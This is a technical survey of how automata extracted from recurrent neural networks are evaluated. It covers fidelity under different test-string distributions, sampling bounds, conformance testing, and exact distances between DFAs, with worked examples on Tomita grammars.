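When the network and the automaton are both perfect on the test strings, fidelity is 100% by definition and adds no information. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*, therefore tried to produce networks with errors. They flipped the labels of four training strings, two accepted and two rejected, trained five types of network on grammars 3, 4 and 7, and extracted automata with 20 clusters. These are the fidelities, from a single trial:

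| Network type | Grammar 3 | Grammar 4 | Grammar 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Elman (a simple recurrent network) | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| MI-RNN (multiplies the input and hidden-state terms) | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| GRU (gates control what it keeps) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| LSTM (gates and a separate memory) | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that most of the networks tolerate noise in the training set, while the MI-RNN is more sensitive to it and therefore classifies and extracts worse. Their results do not support this explanation for the MI-RNN, because all 15 networks, including the three MI-RNNs, have an accuracy of 0.99 on the data without flipped labels. With a network accuracy of 0.99 and a fidelity of 0.40, the automaton's accuracy on the same strings must be about 0.4, so the network had learned grammar 7 and the extraction failed.

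The test also does little to distinguish matching the network from matching the target language. Four flipped labels left the networks so close to the target that fidelity and accuracy can differ by only about one percentage point. With figures rounded to two decimals, readers can't tell whether the automata reproduced the networks' few errors or corrected them. A better test would use networks that are wrong on, say, a tenth of the strings.

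### Choosing the number of clusters by the target

Wang and colleagues chose 20 clusters because their earlier experiments had shown that larger numbers are more likely to give a DFA that is accurate against the target language. They therefore tested fidelity with a setting tuned for recovering the language. Those earlier experiments also used second-order networks, which may be part of the reason the MI-RNN did so badly. When they raised the MI-RNN's number of clusters from 6 to 30, fidelity rose along with accuracy.

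Tuning on the target creates two problems. First, it favours automata that correct the network's errors. Suppose a network is 90% accurate, and 8 clusters give an automaton that agrees with it on 99% of strings, while 12 clusters give the target DFA exactly. A researcher tuning for accuracy would choose 12 clusters, although the resulting automaton has a fidelity of only 90%, and could then report that the automaton outperforms the network. The 8-cluster automaton would have been at most 91% accurate.

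The other problem is the number of attempts. Weiss and colleagues remark that researchers usually run clustering methods with several settings and keep the "best" DFA according to some heuristic. If 13 settings each had an independent 10% chance of producing the correct automaton, at least one would succeed about 75% of the time (1 − 0.9^13). Real settings are not independent, so this figure is only an illustration, but reporting only the best of 13 will overstate how often the method works. Wang and colleagues avoid this by counting every run from 3 to 15 clusters in their success rates.

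For real data nobody has the target DFA, so a result that depends on using it to choose settings is weak evidence of how well a method works in practice. But the network can label as many new strings as researchers like, so they can choose the number of clusters by fidelity on one set of strings and report fidelity on another.

### Which comparison supports which claim

| Claim in a paper | Evidence it needs |
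|---|---|
| The network has learned the language | Network against target, on strings longer than the training strings too |
| The automaton describes the network | Automaton against network, on strings that include some the network gets wrong |
| The method recovers the rule behind the data | Automaton against target by the exact test, with settings chosen without the target |
| The automaton is better than the network | Both against the target, with the same strings and the same score |

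Many papers report only the automaton's accuracy against the target language. This gives no information about the network unless the paper also reports the network's accuracy on the same strings, because the two accuracies together bound the automaton's fidelity to the network.

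## How much does agreement on sampled strings show?

Fidelity, the agreement between the extracted automaton and the network, depends on the test strings. Changing them can move fidelity from 50% to almost 100% for the same network and automaton.

### Fidelity needs a distribution

Let A(x) be the automaton's answer on a string x and R(x) the network's answer. A distribution D gives each string a probability of being drawn. The fidelity of A to R under D is

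fidelity = P( A(x) = R(x) ), for x drawn from D

Agreement is the expected value of a variable that is 1 if A and R give the same answer on a string drawn from D and 0 if they differ. Researchers estimate it by drawing n strings from D and reporting the share on which A and R agree. The result means little unless they also state the range of string lengths, the rule for drawing strings within that range, and the share of accepted strings in the test set.

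Suppose a network has learned grammar 7 (a block of 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s) without error, but the extraction fails and returns a one-state automaton that rejects everything. Grammar 7 accepts only 1,351 of the 1,048,576 strings of length 20, so on strings drawn uniformly from that length, the automaton's fidelity is 99.87%. A test with 1,000 such strings contains 1.3 accepted strings on average. The probability that it contains none, and so gives the automaton a fidelity of 100%, is (1 − 1,351/1,048,576)^1000, or about 28%.

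Grammar 7 accepts 20,876 of the roughly 1.1 quadrillion strings of length 50, or about one in 54 billion. A random sample of 1,000 strings of that length would almost certainly contain none that the grammar accepts.

The next table gives the fidelity of the same automaton to the same network under six distributions.

| How the test strings are drawn | Fidelity of the automaton that rejects everything |
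|---|---|
| Half from the accepted and half from the rejected strings | 50% |
| A length from 0 to 20 first, then a string of that length | 61.9% |
| All strings of length 8 equally likely | 63.7% |
| All strings of up to 20 symbols equally likely | 99.64% |
| All strings of length 20 equally likely | 99.87% |
| All strings of length 50 equally likely | 99.999999998% |

A paper could describe both the 61.9% and the 99.64% as results on "uniform random strings of up to 20 symbols". If every such string is equally likely to be drawn, most will be long, and about half will have exactly 20 symbols. Choosing the length first gives short strings much more weight, and grammar 7 accepts every string of up to three symbols.

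### What papers report as fidelity

Marzouk notes that the field has no agreed measures for comparing extraction methods. He describes measuring agreement with the network on strings drawn uniformly up to several maximum lengths, and he wants at least one of these lengths to exceed the length used for extraction.

In their experiments with randomly generated languages, Weiss and colleagues report agreement separately for the network's training set and for 1,000 random strings at each of four lengths (10, 50, 100 and 1,000). The share of accepted strings in the random samples depends on the language, whereas the training sets contain equal numbers of accepted and rejected strings of each length where possible.

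The same issue affects their check of the networks. They kept only networks with at least 99.9% accuracy on up to 1,000 random strings of each of the lengths 1, 4, 7, ..., 28, and did not control the share of accepted strings. If each string counts once, a network that rejects everything would pass this check for grammar 1, because only four or five of the roughly 7,100 strings would consist of 1s alone. Such a network would still be excluded, because the networks also had to fit the training set perfectly.

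Agreement scores can also leave out the strings that an automaton fails to process. When Weiss and colleagues tested the older method of dividing each hidden value into equal intervals, it did not finish within 1,000 seconds, and the automata it left had missing transitions and often more than 60,000 states. These automata were often over 99% accurate on the strings they could read to the end, but the share of such strings tended to zero at length 1,000. This share, usually called coverage, is needed to interpret the accuracy.

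Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, define fidelity as the sum of |R(x_i) − A(x_i)| over the test strings. When the outputs are 0 or 1, this sum counts disagreements, so a perfect automaton should score 0. They report 100 for every automaton, presumably the percentage of agreement. They also report separate figures for strings that only the automaton accepts and strings that only the network accepts, which are more informative than a single figure. But they don't state how many test strings they used or how long the strings were, so readers can't tell how demanding the test was.

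With natural data, the strings are usually sampled from the data set itself. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019) report in *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction* that an earlier method reached about 70% fidelity on sentiment analysis (classifying texts as positive or negative), even on the training data. This 70% cannot be compared with 99% on random strings of 0s and 1s, because an automaton that always gives the same answer scores only about 50% on a data set with equally many positive and negative texts.

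### Measures that account for rare accepted strings

Several measures do not reward an automaton for simply choosing the more common answer. All of them use four counts. TP is the number of strings that the network and the automaton both accept, TN the number that both reject, FP the number that only the automaton accepts, and FN the number that only the network accepts. The F1 score from the previous section uses the first, third and fourth of these. The other two measures are:

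Balanced accuracy = ½ · ( TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP) )

Matthews coefficient = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √( (TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN) )

Balanced accuracy averages the agreement on strings the network accepts and the agreement on strings it rejects. The Matthews coefficient is a correlation between the automaton's outputs and the network's. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 when the outputs are unrelated.

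The table shows them for three wrong automata for the grammar 7 network, tested on all strings of length 20. One automaton rejects everything, one allows only three blocks (0s, 1s, 0s), and one allows a fifth block of 0s at the end.

| Automaton | Plain agreement | Balanced accuracy | F1 | Matthews coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 99.87% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 (by convention, since the formula gives 0/0) |
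| Allows three blocks | 99.89% | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Allows five blocks | 99.54% | 0.998 | 0.36 | 0.47 |

The five-block automaton has the lowest plain agreement of the three, although it accepts every string the network accepts. It ranks first on the other measures, but its scores on them differ widely. Its balanced accuracy is almost perfect because it wrongly accepts only 4,845 of the more than a million strings the network rejects. Its F1 and Matthews coefficient are low because those 4,845 strings make up 78% of everything it accepts.

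F1 also depends on whether accepted or rejected strings count as positive. If rejected strings do, the automaton that rejects everything scores 0.999. The Matthews coefficient is the same either way.

All of these measures still depend on the distribution of test strings. On a test set in which half the strings are accepted, the five-block automaton's F1 rises from 0.36 to 0.998 and its Matthews coefficient from 0.47 to 0.995. If a sample contains no string that the network accepts, as in 28% of the samples above, balanced accuracy is undefined because TP + FN is zero. The undefined value at least shows the researcher that there is a problem, which plain agreement does not.

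### The guarantee from a sample without disagreements

Let ε be the probability that the automaton and the network disagree on a string drawn from D. The probability that they agree on all of n independent draws is (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). If ε is greater than ln(1/δ)/n, this probability is less than δ. So when a test finds no disagreement, a researcher can state with confidence 1 − δ that

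ε ≤ ln(1/δ) / n

If 1,000 sampled strings show no disagreements, the upper bound on the true disagreement rate at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) is ln(20)/1,000, or about 0.3%. Lowering the bound to 0.01% takes about 30,000 strings. The bound is looser if the test finds disagreements. With ten disagreements in 1,000 strings, an observed fidelity of 99%, the true disagreement rate could be as high as about 1.7% at the same confidence.

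The automaton that rejects every string satisfies this bound. It disagrees with the grammar 7 network on 0.13% of the strings of length 20, and the bound after a clean test of 1,000 strings is 0.3%. That allows more than 3,000 wrong answers at this length, where grammar 7 accepts only 1,351 strings. The guarantee is correct but too weak to show that the automaton accepts any strings. A researcher would need 2,324 random strings to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one that the grammar accepts.

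The bound also requires that the test strings played no part in building or choosing the automaton. If a researcher extracts 13 automata, each using a different number of clusters, tests them all on the same strings and keeps one that shows no disagreement, the bound becomes ln(13/δ)/n, or 0.56% for 1,000 strings.

The bound also applies only to D. The invented network in the previous section, whose hidden number drifts until it rejects every string of 69 or more 1s, agrees with the two-state automaton for grammar 1 on every string of up to 68 symbols. Testing a billion strings of those lengths would make the bound tiny without revealing the error.

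### Sampling inside query learning

Query learning has to test automata while it is still building them, and a teacher that relies on random strings may approve a wrong one. The more proposals there are, the more chances there are for this mistake, so the number of test strings has to grow. Angluin's schedule for the i-th proposal is

n_i = (1/ε) · ( ln(1/δ) + i · ln 2 ), rounded up

With this many strings, an automaton that disagrees with the network on more than a share ε of D passes the i-th test with probability at most δ/2^i. Since δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + … = δ, the probability of ever approving such an automaton is at most δ. This is called a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee, where "approximately" refers to ε and "probably" to δ.

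Muškardin (2024), in *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, sets ε to 0.001 and δ to 0.01 in one experiment, so the schedule requires 5,299 strings for the first proposal, 5,992 for the second and 11,537 for the tenth. *PAC Learning-Based Verification and Model Synthesis* (2015) uses δ for the confidence rather than the probability of failure, so its formula contains ln(1/(1 − δ)). Setting δ to 0.01 there would give a guarantee with 1% confidence.

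*Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (da Silva and Yovine, 2026) still uses the schedule, applying it to transformers. It draws random trees instead of strings because it extracts grammars for nested structures. The sampling needs only the network's accept/reject answers, so it works for any type of network.

### Balanced parentheses

Weiss and colleagues tested how much random sampling misses. They trained a GRU and an LSTM, each with 50 hidden values per layer, to accept strings of the 26 letters and two parentheses only if the parentheses balance. The training sets had about 44,600 strings, with parentheses nested up to 11 deep, and both networks fitted them perfectly. This language isn't regular, so no DFA can match it completely, but a DFA can be correct up to some nesting depth.

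They then ran L* on each network with a limit of 400 seconds and two ways of finding counterexamples. One drew up to 1,000 random strings of each length, starting with the shortest. The other, their abstraction-guided search, compared the proposed DFA with a rough automaton made from the network's hidden states. Both received the same two starting examples. Every DFA that L* proposed handled parentheses correctly up to some depth, and each counterexample raised this depth by one.

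| Network | Search for counterexamples | Depth reached | Agreement with the network on its training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | random strings | 2 | 87.12% |
| GRU | abstraction-guided | 8 | 99.98% |
| LSTM | random strings | 3 | 94.19% |
| LSTM | abstraction-guided | 8 | 99.98% |

For the GRU, the random search found one counterexample after 0.4 seconds, a second after another 33 seconds, and no more. The guided search found ten in about 50 seconds, including an unbalanced string that the network wrongly accepts. The random search found no such errors.

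The random search did badly because strings that expose errors are very rare. An automaton that is correct up to depth 2 misclassifies balanced strings that reach depth 3. Among random strings over these 28 symbols, about one in 3 million is of this kind at length 10, and about one in 34,000 at length 20. A sample of a thousand strings per length will usually contain none.

For the same reason, random strings would also be a poor test of the result. If the GRU is right on strings of length 10, the depth-2 automaton agrees with it on more than 99.9999% of random strings of that length, compared with 87% of the training set. The failure appears on the training set because more than half of its strings are balanced, many of them deeply nested, and the rejected ones are slightly altered balanced strings.

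If the guided search finds no counterexample, this doesn't prove that the automaton and the network agree, as Weiss and colleagues acknowledge. In one of their LSTM experiments on random languages, the search found no counterexample to a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly. When Muškardin ran their program on a network trained on grammar 7, it also stopped at two states, although the language needs five. Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud have since proposed using hyperplanes to divide up the hidden states for this search.

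### Testing all short strings

A researcher can avoid random sampling by testing every string up to some length. There are 65,535 strings of 0s and 1s with at most 15 symbols, which a small network can classify quickly. The result is exact for those lengths because the test includes every rare accepted string. The automaton that rejects everything fails on the empty string, which grammar 7 accepts.

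The result extends to all lengths only under the assumption that the network behaves exactly like a DFA with a known maximum number of states. Marzouk cites the fact that two different minimal DFAs with k states each must disagree on some string of at most 2k − 1 symbols. If the network behaves exactly like a DFA with at most five states, and the extracted automaton also has at most five, then agreement on the 1,023 strings of up to nine symbols proves them equivalent. But nobody knows in advance how many states a trained network needs, or whether any finite number is enough. The invented drifting network needs 70 states, which would mean testing all strings of up to 139 symbols.

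With larger alphabets, the method becomes impractical at much shorter string lengths. The 28-symbol alphabet in the parentheses experiment already gives about 500 million strings of up to six symbols.

### Testing altered accepted strings

Another approach is to make small changes to accepted strings. Weiss and colleagues did this to create rejected examples for balanced parentheses and e-mail addresses, by adding, removing, changing or moving up to nine characters. Many of the resulting strings are almost in the language, and an automaton with a slightly wrong rule is most likely to fail on such strings.

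A uniform random string of length 20 exposes the error in the five-block automaton for grammar 7 with a probability of 0.46%. If a researcher instead picks a random accepted string of that length and flips one random symbol, the probability is 14%, about 31 times as high. Unchanged accepted strings expose the other two wrong automata.

The sampling bound holds for such strings too if the researcher draws them independently, but D is then the distribution of altered strings, and the bound applies only to that distribution. The accepted strings usually come from the target language, so strings that the network accepts for unrelated reasons may be far from them. The e-mail network that accepts 25.net had passed a test set in which half the strings were altered addresses. Random search also found no new counterexample within 400 seconds.

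### Conformance testing

Software engineers use conformance testing to check whether a program matches its specification. The specification is a finite-state machine, and engineers construct test inputs from it that reach every part. In 2022, Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues combined this idea with query learning in *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*. They use the proposed automaton as the specification and choose test strings based on its structure.

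The strictest version is the W-method, which builds each test string from a prefix, a middle and a suffix. The prefixes reach every state and cross every transition of the automaton. The middles are all strings up to a certain length, included to reach states that the network may have and the automaton lacks. The suffixes come from a set that can distinguish any two of the automaton's states.

The four-state DFA for strings without 000 needs nine prefixes: the empty string, 0, 1, 00, 01, 000, 001, 0000 and 0001. Three suffixes, the empty string, 0 and 00, distinguish its states. If the network has no more than four states, no middle string is needed between prefix and suffix, so there are at most 9 · 3 = 27 test strings. Suppose that after 001 the network wrongly behaves as if it had already read one 0 since the last 1. The prefix 001 followed by the suffix 00 gives the test string 00100,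 which the automaton accepts and the network rejects.

If the network behaves like a DFA with at most m states, passing all the tests proves that it is equivalent to the automaton. The cost rises exponentially with the number of extra states the researcher wants to allow for:

| Assumed maximum number of states | Test strings in the W-method | All strings up to 2m − 1 symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 27 | 255 |
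| 10 | 3,429 | about 1 million |
| 20 | about 3.5 million | about 1.1 trillion |

Muškardin considers the method often infeasible in practice, and the maximum number of states is usually unknown. Knowing the target language does not give this maximum, because an automaton that reproduces the network's errors can need many more states than one for the target language.

Muškardin and his colleagues therefore use a random version, called random-W, which creates a fixed number of tests for each state of the automaton. Each test consists of a prefix that reaches the state, a random middle and a randomly chosen suffix. The tests cover every state but prove nothing about the network's behaviour on other strings.

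In one experiment, Muškardin extracted automata from a network trained on balanced parentheses. Random sampling under the PAC schedule, with strings of 4 to 20 symbols, found only two counterexamples before accepting an automaton. Random-W then found six more, each after 15 to 354 tests. Another method, which favors transitions that lead to a different state, needed 1 to 14 tests per counterexample because its strings are mostly parentheses, with few symbols wasted on letters.

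The approved automaton may well satisfy its guarantee of at most 0.1% disagreement, since random strings rarely contain nested parentheses. A method that searches where disagreements are likely can find them quickly even if they are very rare under D.

Muškardin also compared the two approaches on a network trained on grammar 3. The table gives the number of states of each proposed automaton and the number of tests needed to find a counterexample to it.

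| Proposal | Random sampling: states | Tests | Random-W: states | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 33,929 | 5 | 1,428 |
| 4 | 21 | 20,143 | 26 | 11 |
| 5 | 25 | 30,111 | 39 | 124 |
| 6 | 46 | none found | 257 | 12 |

The third proposal is the correct DFA for grammar 3, so every later counterexample is a string that the network gets wrong. Random-W continued to a tenth proposal with 431 states, and after the third it never needed more than 124 tests to find a counterexample. Once the automaton includes one of the network's errors, tests that start from the automaton's states soon reach other errors nearby.

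The third proposal went through 33,929 random tests, but under the settings of the parentheses experiment the schedule stops after 6,685, so this run must have used stricter settings. With the looser ones, the five-state automaton would probably have passed random sampling, and the network would have looked free of errors. These counts come from a single run, so the exact numbers matter less than the difference between the two columns.

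Conformance testing loses the PAC guarantee because the bound requires independent strings from one fixed distribution, whereas random-W changes its strings with every new proposal. da Silva and Yovine make the same point about the strings that a learning algorithm queries. A single disagreement proves that the automaton and the network differ, but finding none does not bound how often they disagree. A researcher can use conformance tests to look for disagreements and a separate random sample to estimate how often they occur under a stated distribution.

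An automaton can agree with a network on almost all of a test set and still disagree with it on many other strings. *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers* (Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig, 2023) describes an 18-state automaton from the TAYSIR contest that had an error rate of 0.0002% on the organizers' hidden test set, but stronger testing found many counterexamples.

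## How far is an extracted automaton from the true one?

A program can compare an extracted automaton with the true one without sampling strings, because both are finite. It can decide whether they accept the same strings and, if they don't, find a string on which they differ. It can also count exactly how many strings of a given length they classify differently.

This section uses the invented extraction described at the start as its example. The target automaton accepts every string without 000 and has the states A, B, C and D as before. The extraction returned a five-state DFA that accepts every string without 0000. It is in state T, its only rejecting state, once 0000 has occurred. Until then, it is in state P, Q, R or S when the string so far ends in zero, one, two or three 0s, respectively.

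### Testing for equality

One test minimises both machines and then tries to match their states, beginning with the two start states and following each symbol in both. In the example the minimal machines have four and five states, so no match is possible. Minimising a DFA with n states and k symbols takes time proportional to kn log n (Almeida, Moreira and Reis, 2009, *Testing the Equivalence of Regular Languages*).

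Another test skips minimisation and runs both machines side by side:

1. Put the pair of start states, (A, P), on a list.
2. Take the oldest unexamined pair. If one of its states accepts and the other rejects, stop, because the machines differ.
3. Otherwise find the pair that each symbol leads to, and add it to the list if it is new.
4. If no unexamined pairs remain, the two languages are equal.

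The pairs and the moves between them form the product automaton. For the example it has eight reachable pairs out of a possible 20:

| Pair | Next on 0 | Next on 1 | Target | Extracted automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A, P) start | (B, Q) | (A, P) | accept | accept |
| (B, Q) | (C, R) | (A, P) | accept | accept |
| (C, R) | (D, S) | (A, P) | accept | accept |
| (D, S) | (D, T) | (D, P) | reject | accept |
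| (D, P) | (D, Q) | (D, P) | reject | accept |
| (D, Q) | (D, R) | (D, P) | reject | accept |
| (D, R) | (D, S) | (D, P) | reject | accept |
| (D, T) | (D, T) | (D, T) | reject | reject |

The search stops at the fourth pair it examines, (D, S), which it reached by reading 000. Because it takes the oldest pair first, no shorter string can separate the machines. The algorithms that Almeida and colleagues present take the newest pair first. They give the same answer on whether the machines are equivalent, but the first separating string they find may not be the shortest.

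Two machines with m and n states have at most mn pairs of states, but Hopcroft and Karp's 1971 algorithm needs far fewer steps because it groups states instead of listing pairs. When the same string leads to a state in each machine, the algorithm merges the two states' groups, and it never compares states already in the same group. Each merge leaves one group fewer, so there are at most m + n − 1 merges. Almeida and colleagues put the running time at roughly k(m + n) for an alphabet of k symbols, and their variant stops at the first conflict, a pair in which one state accepts and the other rejects. Comparing the five-state DFA for grammar 3 with Muškardin's extracted 431-state automaton takes at most 435 merges, against a possible 2,155 pairs. If the algorithm finds no conflict, it has built what *Evaluating Massively Parallel Algorithms for DFA Minimisation, Equivalence Checking and Inclusion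 Checking* (2025) calls a bisimulation, a relation between the two machines' states that every symbol preserves.

Checking equivalence is fast here because the automata are deterministic. If a clustering method kept all conflicting moves between clusters instead of only the most frequent one, it would return a nondeterministic automaton, which can have several next states for one symbol. Deciding equivalence for such automata is PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

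Checking exact equality on the Tomita grammars therefore takes little computation, and a perfect test score does not establish it. But the check gives only a yes or no, so an automaton that is wrong on a single string fails just like one that rejects every string.

### Counting the strings on which they differ

The symmetric difference of two languages contains the strings that one of them accepts and the other does not. A graded distance at length N is the share of all strings of that length that fall in it:

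d_N = (number of strings of length N in the symmetric difference) / k^N

The extracted automaton's error rate on all strings of length N, which is one minus its accuracy, can be computed without sampling. Let M be a matrix with a row and a column for each state pair in the product automaton, where entry (i, j) is the number of symbols that lead from pair i to pair j. Then entry (i, j) of M^N is the number of strings of length N that lead from i to j. Adding the entries in the start pair's row of M^N for all pairs in which one state accepts and the other rejects gives the size of the symmetric difference at length N. Dividing this by the number of strings of length N gives the error rate.

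Counting by hand is easier when the strings are extended one symbol at a time. The number of strings that reach a pair is the sum of the counts from the previous step for the pairs that lead to it.

| Length | (A, P) | (B, Q) | (C, R) | (D, S) | (D, P) | (D, Q) | (D, R) | (D, T) | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
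| 5 | 13 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| 6 | 24 | 13 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 12 |
| 7 | 44 | 24 | 13 | 8 | 12 | 5 | 2 | 20 | 27 |
| 8 | 81 | 44 | 24 | 15 | 27 | 12 | 5 | 48 | 59 |

The machines differ on 59 of the 256 strings of length 8, so d_8 is 23.0%. At length 20 they differ on 324,020 of 1,048,576 strings, or 30.9%. The calculation stays fast for long strings, since M^1000 can be computed with 14 matrix multiplications. If a test draws 0s and 1s with unequal probabilities, replacing the counts in M with those probabilities gives the exact error rate for that test.

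The product automaton also shows whether the extracted automaton accepts too much or too little. Walkinshaw and Bogdanov, in *Automated Comparison of State-Based Software Models*, object that an accuracy of 50% does not show this. Here every conflicting pair consists of a rejecting state of the target and an accepting state of the extracted automaton, so every error is a string that the extracted automaton wrongly accepts.

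### Two shares that move in opposite directions

The Jaccard distance divides the same count of disagreements by a smaller number, the number of strings that at least one machine accepts. In the example, the extracted automaton accepts everything the target accepts, so this is the number of strings the extracted automaton accepts, which is 208 at length 8. The Jaccard distance is then 59/208, or 28.4%.

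| Length | Share of all strings, "no 0000" | Jaccard distance, "no 0000" | Share of all strings, automaton that rejects everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.5% | 13.3% | 81.3% |
| 8 | 23.0% | 28.4% | 58.2% |
| 14 | 29.9% | 45.9% | 35.2% |
| 20 | 30.9% | 59.2% | 21.3% |
| 50 | 15.5% | 90.0% | 1.7% |
| 100 | 2.7% | 99.0% | 0.03% |
| 200 | 0.07% | 99.99% | 0.000006% |

The share of all strings on which the two machines disagree peaks at 31.0% at length 18 and then falls towards 0, while the Jaccard distance rises towards 1. This happens because the number of all strings doubles with each extra symbol, while the number without 0000 grows by a factor of about 1.928 and the number without 000 by about 1.839. A long random string therefore almost certainly contains 0000, and both machines reject it. But nearly all the long strings that the extracted automaton accepts contain 000, so the target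 rejects them.

The choice of length can reverse a ranking. When distance is measured as a share of all strings, up to length 15 the "no 0000" automaton is closer to the target than one that rejects everything, but from length 16 on it is farther away. The Jaccard distance avoids this reversal because an automaton that rejects everything has a distance of 1 at every length where the target accepts a string.

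Wang and colleagues compared networks and automata on 100,000 strings of length 200. If those strings were uniformly random, the "no 0000" automaton would make about 68 errors, for an accuracy of 99.93%. Longer strings can be an easier test for an automaton, even though they are harder for a network, whose hidden state can drift.

### Choosing a weight for each length

Combining the distances at all lengths into one number requires a weight for each length. If a test draws the length uniformly from 0 to 20, the distance between the two machines is 21.7%. If it draws uniformly from all strings of up to 20 symbols, the distance is 30.9%, the same as at length 20 alone, because about half of those strings have 20 symbols.

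Both schemes ignore every string of more than 20 symbols. Geometric weights ignore none. After each symbol the string continues with probability γ and otherwise ends, so length N has probability (1 − γ)γ^N. Every string then has some chance of being drawn, and the distance is 0 only if the two languages are equal. It still depends heavily on γ:

| Average length (γ) | "No 0000" | Automaton that rejects everything |
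|---|---|---|
| 1 (0.5) | 1.7% | 97.7% |
| 9 (0.9) | 16.5% | 64.5% |
| 99 (0.99) | 11.1% | 12.5% |
| 999 (0.999) | 1.5% | 1.4% |

Measuring distance at a single length can also miss an error completely. For example, grammar 5 requires an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. If an extraction returns a two-state automaton that only checks the 1s, the distance at length 20 is 0, because any string of even length with an even number of 1s also has an even number of 0s. At length 21 the automaton wrongly accepts half of all strings.

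The distance is best reported at several string lengths, both odd and even, starting with short ones. When accepted strings are rare, the Jaccard distance is also worth reporting, because the share of all strings on which the two automata disagree will be close to 0 for almost any extracted automaton that rejects most strings.

### Distances without a length

Taking the limit of a distance as strings grow longer would remove the need to choose a length, but Parker, Yancey and Yancey (2016) show in *Regular Language Distance and Entropy* that the Jaccard distance at exact length N may have no limit. For example, the distance from the faulty automaton for grammar 5 to the true one alternates between 0 and 1. Counting all strings of up to N symbols does not solve this, because the distance for the same pair then alternates between values close to 1/3 and 2/3.

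Parker and colleagues therefore average the distances for all lengths up to N and let N grow. They prove that this average always has a limit, which is 1/2 for the faulty grammar 5 automaton. They also prove that the limit is rarely informative, because it lies strictly between 0 and 1 only if the two languages, their intersection, their union and their symmetric difference all have the same entropy.

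Entropy here is the exponential growth rate of a language, the limit of log2(number of accepted strings of up to N symbols) / N as N grows. Unlike the measure Wang and colleagues use to rank the Tomita grammars, it depends only on the accepted strings. It equals the base-2 logarithm of the largest eigenvalue of the automaton's transition matrix after useless states, such as the dead state, are removed. The language without 000 has entropy log2(1.839) = 0.879, and the language without 0000 has entropy 0.947. Because the entropies differ, the averaged Jaccard distance between the two languages is 1, the same as between two languages with no string in common.

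A distance built directly on entropy, the entropy of the symmetric difference divided by that of the union, fares no better. Parker and colleagues prove that it is 1 whenever the two languages have different entropies. They recommend the entropy sum instead, which adds the entropy of the strings only in the first language to that of the strings only in the second. For the target without 000 it gives:

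| Extracted automaton | Entropy sum distance |
|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 0.879 |
| Accepts strings without 00 | 0.879 |
| Accepts strings without 0000 | 0.947 |
| Accepts everything | 1 |

The automata closest to the true one include the one that rejects everything, which the measure places at the same distance as an automaton whose only error is to forbid 00 instead of 000. The measure does worse on grammars 1, 2 and 7. The number of strings they accept grows at most polynomially with string length, so their entropy is 0, and so is the entropy sum distance from each of them to the automaton that rejects everything.

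Entropy measures how fast the number of errors grows with string length, but a benchmark needs the number itself. Parker and colleagues had other uses in mind, such as organising large collections of regular expressions for network defence. For a single extraction on a small grammar, the exact distance at each length is more useful than limiting measures such as entropy.

### Comparing the state graphs

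Two automata can also be compared by their states and transitions. Walkinshaw and Bogdanov, who work with models of software, regard language and structure as complementary, because two machines can have similar structures and very different languages, or the reverse. A structural comparison has to work out which states correspond, which is difficult because states carry no labels and any two could match. *Computing the Structural Difference between State-Based Models* (Bogdanov and Walkinshaw, 2009) presents an algorithm for this, PLTSDiff.

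Their models leave out dead states, so the target has three states and five transitions, and the extracted automaton has four states and seven transitions. With A matched to P, B to Q and C to R, all five of the target's transitions appear in the extracted automaton. It also has an extra state, S, with one transition into it on 0 and one out of it on 1. Walkinshaw and Bogdanov summarise such comparisons with the F-measure, which has the same formula as F1. Here the F-measure over transitions is 2·5 / (5 + 7), or 0.83.

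This score does not depend on string length, and a researcher can see from the list of added parts that the automaton counts one zero too many before it rejects. But the score does not measure how much this mistake matters. It stays at 0.83 while the Jaccard distance rises from 28% at length 8 to 99% at length 100.

A score of 1 can also be misleading. If the automaton extracted for grammar 5 has the right states and transitions but accepts when both counts are odd instead of even, its graph is identical to the true one, but it is wrong on every string of even length. Walkinshaw and Bogdanov's models don't mark accepting states and accept every sequence of symbols for which a path exists. They can therefore represent only languages in which every prefix of an accepted string is also accepted, which holds for grammars 1, 4 and 7 but not for the other four. To work for DFAs in general, the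 comparison has to include which states accept.

The opposite error is to count two automata as different when they accept the same language but differ in size, like the 14-state and three-state DFAs for strings that contain 11. Minimising both automata before comparing them removes this error.

### Can anyone compute the distance to a network?

All these calculations need two finite machines, and a network may not be one. In *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Reda Marzouk and Colin de la Higuera study recurrent language models, which give each string a weight, usually meant as a probability, instead of accepting or rejecting it. They compare them with probabilistic automata, whose transitions carry probabilities. The answers depend on what one assumes about the network:

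| Assumption about the network | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU units, exact arithmetic | Does it give every string the same weight as the automaton? | Undecidable |
| ReLU units, exact arithmetic | How far apart are they, by any distance? | Not computable |
| ReLU units, exact arithmetic | Do they agree on all strings of up to m symbols? | EXP-hard |
| Weights sum to 1, any computable activation | Do they differ by more than c on some string? | Decidable |
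| Weights sum to 1, any computable activation | Do they differ by more than c on some string of up to N symbols? | NP-hard |

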